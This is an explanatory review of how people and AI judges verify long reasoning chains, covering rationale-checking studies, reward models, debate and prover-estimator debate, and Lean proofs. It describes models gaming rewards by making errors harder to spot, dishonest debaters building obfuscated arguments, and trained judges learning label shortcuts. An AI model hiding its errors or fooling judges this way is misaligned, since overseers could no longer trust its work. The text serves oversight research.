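| Answer and arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people shown the full rationale accepted more of the right answers and exactly as many of the wrong ones. The paper concludes that rationales make people accept more answers whether they are right or wrong, but these figures support that only for right answers. The rationale carried some information, but it did not help people reject wrong answers, more than half of which they still accepted. Each figure rests on about a hundred judgments, so a gap of seven points, such as 54 versus 47 percent, could easily be due to chance.

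When participants said the rationale had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they judged the answer correct 87 percent of the time, but only 56 percent of their judgments were right. When they said it had not helped, they judged the answer correct 36 percent of the time, and 67 percent of their judgments were right. Feeling that they had followed the argument was evidently a poor sign that the answer was correct. But participants judged only the answers, so accepting a correct answer counted as a right judgment even if the rationale had flawed steps.

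In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did ask 800 online workers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Each worker saw one picture with a short story, a model's moral verdict on it and the rationale for the verdict. The researchers had planted a single error in most of the rationales. Workers reported an error in 69 percent of rationales with a planted contradiction, 66 percent of those with an invented detail and 39 percent of those that skipped a critical premise.

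They also said yes for 15.5 percent of the clean rationales, so some who flagged a flawed one may have been objecting to something else. If people raise such false alarms equally often on flawed rationales, the real detection rates are about 63, 60 and 28 percent. These rates are the closest thing here to measured values of d for ordinary readers, and they are well below 0.8. The figure for omissions partly reflects a difference in standards, because a rationale that leaves out a premise may not contain a false line.

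Workers found fewer errors when the rationale used confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Those who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report an error, though the correlation was modest. A skipped premise barely lowered agreement, which averaged 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for clean rationales. Asking these workers only for an overall score would therefore hardly have distinguished the two. The problem is probably worse for moral questions than for arithmetic because readers already have opinions about them, which is why Park and colleagues chose them.

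Readers who want to check a long rationale carefully say it is hard to keep track of. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users, who complained that rationales were long and repetitive and that they could not trace conclusions back to premises. The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that marks suspicious steps and draws lines from each one to the steps that depend on it. Sixteen people tried it on two rationales, one of them a 97-step calculation, and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.0 for judging whether the reasoning was correct.

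Those are opinions about the tool. Chen and colleagues did not report how many errors the sixteen found, and nobody read the same rationales as plain text for comparison. They did test the tool's automatic part on 13 rationales, and it marked 80 percent of the wrong sentences. But only 31 percent of the sentences it marked were wrong, so a person still has to sort out the false alarms.

One participant noticed that the second rationale, about a baseball statistic, first presents a figure as uncertain and then repeats it as fact in later steps. A rater who starts near the end, or checks only that each line agrees with the earlier ones, would miss the doubt.

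### The missing experiment

These studies show that readers miss many errors, but not that they miss more when they give one verdict than when they judge each step, which is claim 3. None of them compared a rater's confidence in a whole rationale with the product of the same rater's confidence in its steps. The closest is a survey of physicians by Arkes and colleagues, which made that comparison for two medical events, with no text to check.

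An experiment could test both points at once. Experts would first label every step in rationales of 5, 20 or 40 steps. Raters would then read the rationales without an answer key, seeing one step at a time so nobody could skip any. One group would mark each step right or wrong, and a second would just move on to the next. At the end, everyone would accept or reject the rationale and say how likely it was that every step was correct. A third group would also state, for each step, how likely it was to be right if the steps above it were right. Because these estimates are conditional on the earlier steps, the product rule applies whether or not the errors are independent.

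If the first two groups accepted the same number of flawed rationales, the rating form would make no difference when people read every line. A fourth group, free to skim and give a single score, would show how much reading every line affects that number.

The accounts of overestimation make different predictions about the stated confidence. Suppose that steps are 95 percent reliable and raters catch 80 percent of the wrong ones, so that each passed step is about 99 percent reliable. For rationales in which the rater has found no error, the predictions are:

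| | 5 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share actually sound | 95% | 81% | 66% |
| Noise, with 10% of memories misread | 86% | 75% | 63% |
| Anchoring on one step | 95 to 99% | 81 to 99% | 66 to 99% |
| Averaging | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Taking steps as settled | 99 to 100% | 99 to 100% | 99 to 100% |

Under the noise account, raters would be slightly too cautious at all three lengths. Showing raters their own step-by-step figures before the final question should help separate anchoring from the other explanations. Raters who anchor should do no better, because the misleading number would be in front of them. Raters who had treated small doubts as settled would see those doubts listed again, and some who average only because multiplying is too much to do in their heads might start to multiply.

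Comparing a rater's overall confidence with the product of their per-step figures could mislead. If noise makes people report 89 percent for steps that are 99 percent reliable, the product over twenty steps is 10 percent. An overall answer of 75 percent would then look like a huge overestimate, even though it is below the true figure of about 82 percent. The researchers would have to compare both numbers with the share of accepted rationales that the experts had found sound.

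The experiment can be small if the rating form has a large effect. In the earlier example, raters accepted 38 percent of flawed rationales when they gave a single score and 13 percent when they marked every line. About 45 flawed rationales per group, each read by a different person, would usually be enough to detect that difference. Detecting a difference between 20 and 13 percent would take more than 400 per group.

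## What follows for training and oversight

Raters who give a single score may accept more flawed rationales than raters who mark every step. If they do, the effect on a model trained on their scores depends on whether they miss errors at random or always miss the same kinds.

Random misses weaken training without stopping it. Take two rationales that differ only in that one contains an error, and a rater who notices the error 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random. This rater prefers the sound rationale in 80 percent of comparisons. If q is the share of comparisons that the sound rationale wins, the usual training rule makes

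−q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(Δ))

as small as possible, where Δ is the sound rationale's lead in reward. The minimum comes where σ(Δ) = q, so Δ = ln(q / (1 − q)). With q at 80 percent, the sound rationale leads by about 1.4. If raters never notice the error, each rationale wins half the time and the lead is zero. Both then earn the same reward, and training does nothing to remove the error.

Suppose that 4 percent of a model's steps contain an error that raters always catch and 1 percent contain an error that they never catch. Raters accept 44 percent of its twenty-step rationales, and 36 percent are sound. If training corrects all the visible errors, 82 percent of the rationales will be sound, which is a large improvement, but raters will accept all of them. If training instead corrects half of the visible errors and turns the other half into errors that raters miss, raters will still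 accept every rationale, but only 54 percent will be sound.

The second outcome is possible because a model can earn a better rating by making an error harder to see. Park and colleagues found that confident wording alone made readers report fewer errors. Barnes and Christiano argue in *Debate update* (2020) that when nobody knows the true answer, most incentives will favour answers that sound plausible to human supervisors, but they did not measure this effect.

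### Which links have evidence

Lightman and colleagues tested part of this account by training small reward models on the same solutions with three kinds of label. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model to produce the first two kinds. The first was a label for each step up to the first mistake. The second was a single label for the whole solution, positive only if the large model had rated every step correct. The third came from a program that checked the final answer. They then used each small reward model to pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem.

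The models trained on step labels picked a correct answer most often, followed by those trained on single verdicts and then those trained on answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two to flawed solutions that pass an answer check because they reach the correct answer. This is some evidence that generous labels make a worse reward model. The step labels and single verdicts came from the same judge reading the same steps, so the step labels were more useful because they showed where the first mistake was, instead of only that there was one.

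However, the researchers trained only the reward models, not the model that wrote the solutions. They also counted a chosen solution as correct if its final answer was correct, so the results don't show how many of the chosen solutions had sound reasoning. None of the studies described here had people approve flawed rationales, trained a model on that approval and then counted its errors, so the effect of such training on a model's errors is an inference.

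In mathematics, training can reward flawed reasoning even without any human misjudgment. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) write in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* that reasoning models learn mainly from rewards for correct final answers, and that flawed rationales can also earn these rewards. Raters' mistakes matter more for questions without an answer key.

### Combining the marks on steps

Step-level rating gives each solution many marks, but training usually requires a single number. Lightman and colleagues, in their largest experiment, trained a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. They multiplied these probabilities to score each solution, then picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each problem. This method solved 78.2 percent of 500 competition-style problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions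 to choose from, it solved 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison is less clean than the one with small models.

Combining the step scores in other ways can reverse the ranking of two chains of reasoning. Suppose chain A has twenty steps that each score 0.95, while chain B has nineteen steps that score 0.99 and one that scores 0.50.

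| Rule | Chain A | Chain B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 | 0.99¹⁹ × 0.50 ≈ 0.41 | B |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.966 | B |

If each step's score is the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole chain is sound. Lightman and colleagues' labels suit this kind of score because their raters stopped at the first mistake.

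If the step scores are unconditional, the lowest score is only an upper limit on the probability that every step is correct. It is exact when the steps' errors all fall in the same chains, and it can be far too high when they fall in different ones.

The mean is the expected share of correct steps. It suits a list of independent facts, but in a proof one mistake can invalidate everything after it. Like the product, the mean gives B the higher score, but it does so because the weak step barely lowers it. Raising that step from 0.50 to 0.99 would double B's product, from 0.41 to 0.82, but would raise its mean only from 0.966 to 0.99. A model can also raise its mean by padding. Adding eighty trivial steps that each score 1 would raise B's mean to 0.993 without changing its product or minimum.

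Multiplying the step scores penalizes longer solutions when the reward model scores correct steps too low. If it never gives a step more than 0.98, a flawless solution scores at most 0.82 when written in ten lines and at most 0.67 when written in twenty. Lightman and colleagues noticed a slight bias against solutions with more steps. A model trained on such scores might learn to pack more into each line, which would make its work harder to check.

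*Let's Verify Step by Step* found little difference between scoring a solution by the product of its step scores and scoring it by the minimum. When neutral steps counted as positive, selecting by the product solved 78.2 percent of the problems and selecting by the minimum solved 77.6 percent. When neutral steps counted as negative, the figures were 77.4 and 77.8 percent. The rule matters little when picking the best of many solutions because a solution whose steps all score near 1 does well under either one. It should matter more when someone reads the score as a probability or compares solutions of different lengths.

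### Automated judges

Careful marking by experts is expensive, at about $15 per rationale for DeltaBench, so developers would like language models to do it. Sun and colleagues tested whether models can find flaws that the final answer doesn't reveal. They took mathematics problems with good solutions and introduced flaws in four ways without changing the answer. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

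Of the nine models, Claude Fable 5 did best, detecting 83.4 percent of the flawed solutions. GPT-5 detected 51.6 percent and the older o1 only 25.2 percent, though all nine could solve at least 94.7 percent of the problems themselves. The 195 American adults who did the same grading detected 74.5 percent of the flawed solutions.

So the strongest model did better than these people, and most of the other models did worse. But the comparison favours the people in some ways. They graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded competition problems, on which the models did less well. People also marked down 17 percent of the flawless solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5 percent, so some of the people's success came from grading more strictly.

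Some flaws in the test are not wrong steps. Every line of a shuffled solution can be true, and many teachers would accept a solution that skips a line. In one example, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution to a problem about a collection of 60 cars and trucks, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also checks the answer by noting that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, so full marks are too generous but not absurd.

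In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four openly available models had accepted and raised the final answer by one without changing the reasoning. The models reversed their verdicts in 50 to 87 percent of cases, so they had evidently relied on the answer being right. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on final answers causes this habit, but did not test that. Process reward models, which are trained to judge steps, had similar trouble with the flawed solutions.

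Checking answers against a key already filters out wrong ones, but it misses flawed rationales that reach the right answer. A judge that underestimates how per-step errors compound helps least with these rationales, because it tends to pass them.

Training a judge on more step labels will not help if the judge can learn a pattern in the labels instead of how to recognise errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines tests in which a judge reads the log of an AI agent's run and names the step where it went wrong. In one set of 311 runs of a text game, the test makers had planted one error in each run. For example, an agent says that a book is ready to be put away before it has found the book. To recognise that mistake, the judge has to compare the step with earlier ones.

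Without special training, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 identified the step with the planted error in 56 to 59 percent of runs. A simple program that looked at the words of one step at a time identified it in all 311 runs. Planting the error had also stopped the agent from writing any reasoning afterwards, so the faulty step was the last one with reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs.

Xu and Gao then trained two small models as judges on the labels, and both scored almost 100 percent. But when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9. The trained judges had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped, which the researchers could not have seen from the near-perfect scores alone.

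Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than a model's own. On a different test, GPT-4.1 found 54.5 percent of the failures that agents had produced by themselves, while a program reading one turn at a time found 20 percent. That result comes from only 55 failures, but it suggests the models were doing some real checking.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

Debate is a proposal for supervising arguments that are too long for a person to check. Two AI systems defend opposite answers. One splits its argument into subclaims, the other disputes one of them, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until the dispute is small enough for a human to judge. A dispute about a large program might narrow to which version of a library is installed, which the judge can settle without reading the rest.

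Debate works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano tried debate with people in both roles and found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

For example, a computer test can quickly show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime, though finding its factors may be practically impossible. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and assert, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these assertions must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which. Barnes and Christiano think that a judge could see through this case, because finding factors is obviously harder than running the test. They worried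 more about physics questions, including one about icebergs, where they found no way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones.

Spot checks are little help. Suppose a dishonest argument has a thousand steps and one is wrong. Checking a hundred steps at random will find the mistake 10 percent of the time. If a judge starts out undecided between this argument and an honest one of the same length, and a hundred checks find no mistake, the chance that the argument being checked is honest rises only from 50 to about 53 percent.

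Judges who underestimate how errors compound will be too willing to accept dishonest arguments, but multiplying the probabilities correctly may lead them to reject honest ones as well. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments, which had about thirty claims each before they were half finished. A judge who is 99 percent sure of each of thirty claims and multiplies them gets only a 74 percent chance that all are true. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws.

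The problem matters for plans to rely on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe, and lists a way around obfuscated arguments as one of the requirements.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, is called Alice, and the other, the estimator, is called Bob. After Alice gives her answer and Bob says how likely it is to be right, each round goes as follows:

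1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and Bob loses the same amount. Most rounds compare Bob's probability for the claim with the probability implied by his estimates for the subclaims. The last round compares it with a human verdict. Alice is also more likely to receive an initial reward if Bob considers her answer more probable.

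Suppose Alice presents an argument with twenty subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob, the other debater, knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then gives each subclaim a 95 percent chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. Multiplying the twenty probabilities would have given the argument a 36 percent chance, but Bob can avoid that mistake because he states how the errors depend on each other.

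If Alice picks a subclaim for the human to judge and says that 95 percent is too low, she gains 0.05 in nineteen cases out of twenty and loses 0.95 in the other. Her average gain is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0, and it is also 0 if she says "too high." She therefore gains nothing on average in this round from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for a Bob who uses somewhat more computation than Alice. Their bound on his computation contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about 10¹⁸ for twenty, so real debates would have to split each claim into only a few subclaims. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. Bob must also have access to whatever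 Alice knows. If she is a much stronger model, she may know where the flaw is when he doesn't.

An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's truth value changes with a probability of at most ε, the main claim's truth value changes with a probability of at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug is stable with ρ = 4, because many studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

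A chain of reasoning is much less stable than an argument that rests on many independent pieces of evidence. If all twenty steps have to be correct, ρ is 20, because a 5 percent error rate at each step can make every chain unsound if no two errors fall in the same chain. Splitting the chain in half in each round lowers ρ to 2 but adds rounds. A useful training signal takes roughly ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of rounds. A chain of 1,024 steps takes ten halvings and therefore about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, debates, so debate reduces the work only a little compared with checking each step. It reduces the work much more when the argument rests on many independent pieces of evidence.

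Alice may lose even when she is right if she has no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Discussing *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but said that the protocol does not solve her original examples. She had asked how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge can always avoid being fooled without telling them apart, by rejecting both. She also pointed out that the definition of stability at the time ruled out proofs that need every step to be correct.

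That definition contained a mistake that made the main theorem wrong. Three new co-authors later found the mistake, and the July 2026 version includes their fix.

The first attempt to train models this way gave poor results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, debate questions about long passages of text. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. Alice's rewards stayed near or below zero, and her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can achieve, but they do not consider it a refutation. They kept the debates short and did not test obfuscated arguments. Because the debaters could barely split up a claim, the experiment is weak evidence of how stronger models would do.

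Even a perfect Bob would depend on the person who judges the last claim. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls systematic human error a major problem for debate. If people always misjudge a certain kind of claim, Alice can steer the debate towards it. Narrowing the question helps people catch errors they miss because an argument is long, but not errors they would miss even in a single line.

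### Proofs that a program can check

For mathematics, a stricter option is to require debaters to prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention this as a possible companion to debate. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the rules of logic. Apart from bugs in the checker, the per-step reliability of an accepted proof is therefore 1, so errors don't compound however long the proof is.

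But the checker doesn't test whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone formalises the cyclist's problem and writes into the assumptions that her average speed is (20 + 30)/2, Lean will accept a proof that she gets home at 14:48, because that follows from the assumption. If the assumptions are instead that she rides out at 20 kilometres an hour and back at 30, nobody can prove line 2, which exposes the mistake. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, and errors there can compound too. If a theorem depends on ten definitions, each with a 99 percent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is about 90 percent.

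In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, the reader mainly has to check whether the formal theorem matches the claim in the text. Otherwise, the reader has to check the whole argument line by line, and a single missed mistake may invalidate the result.
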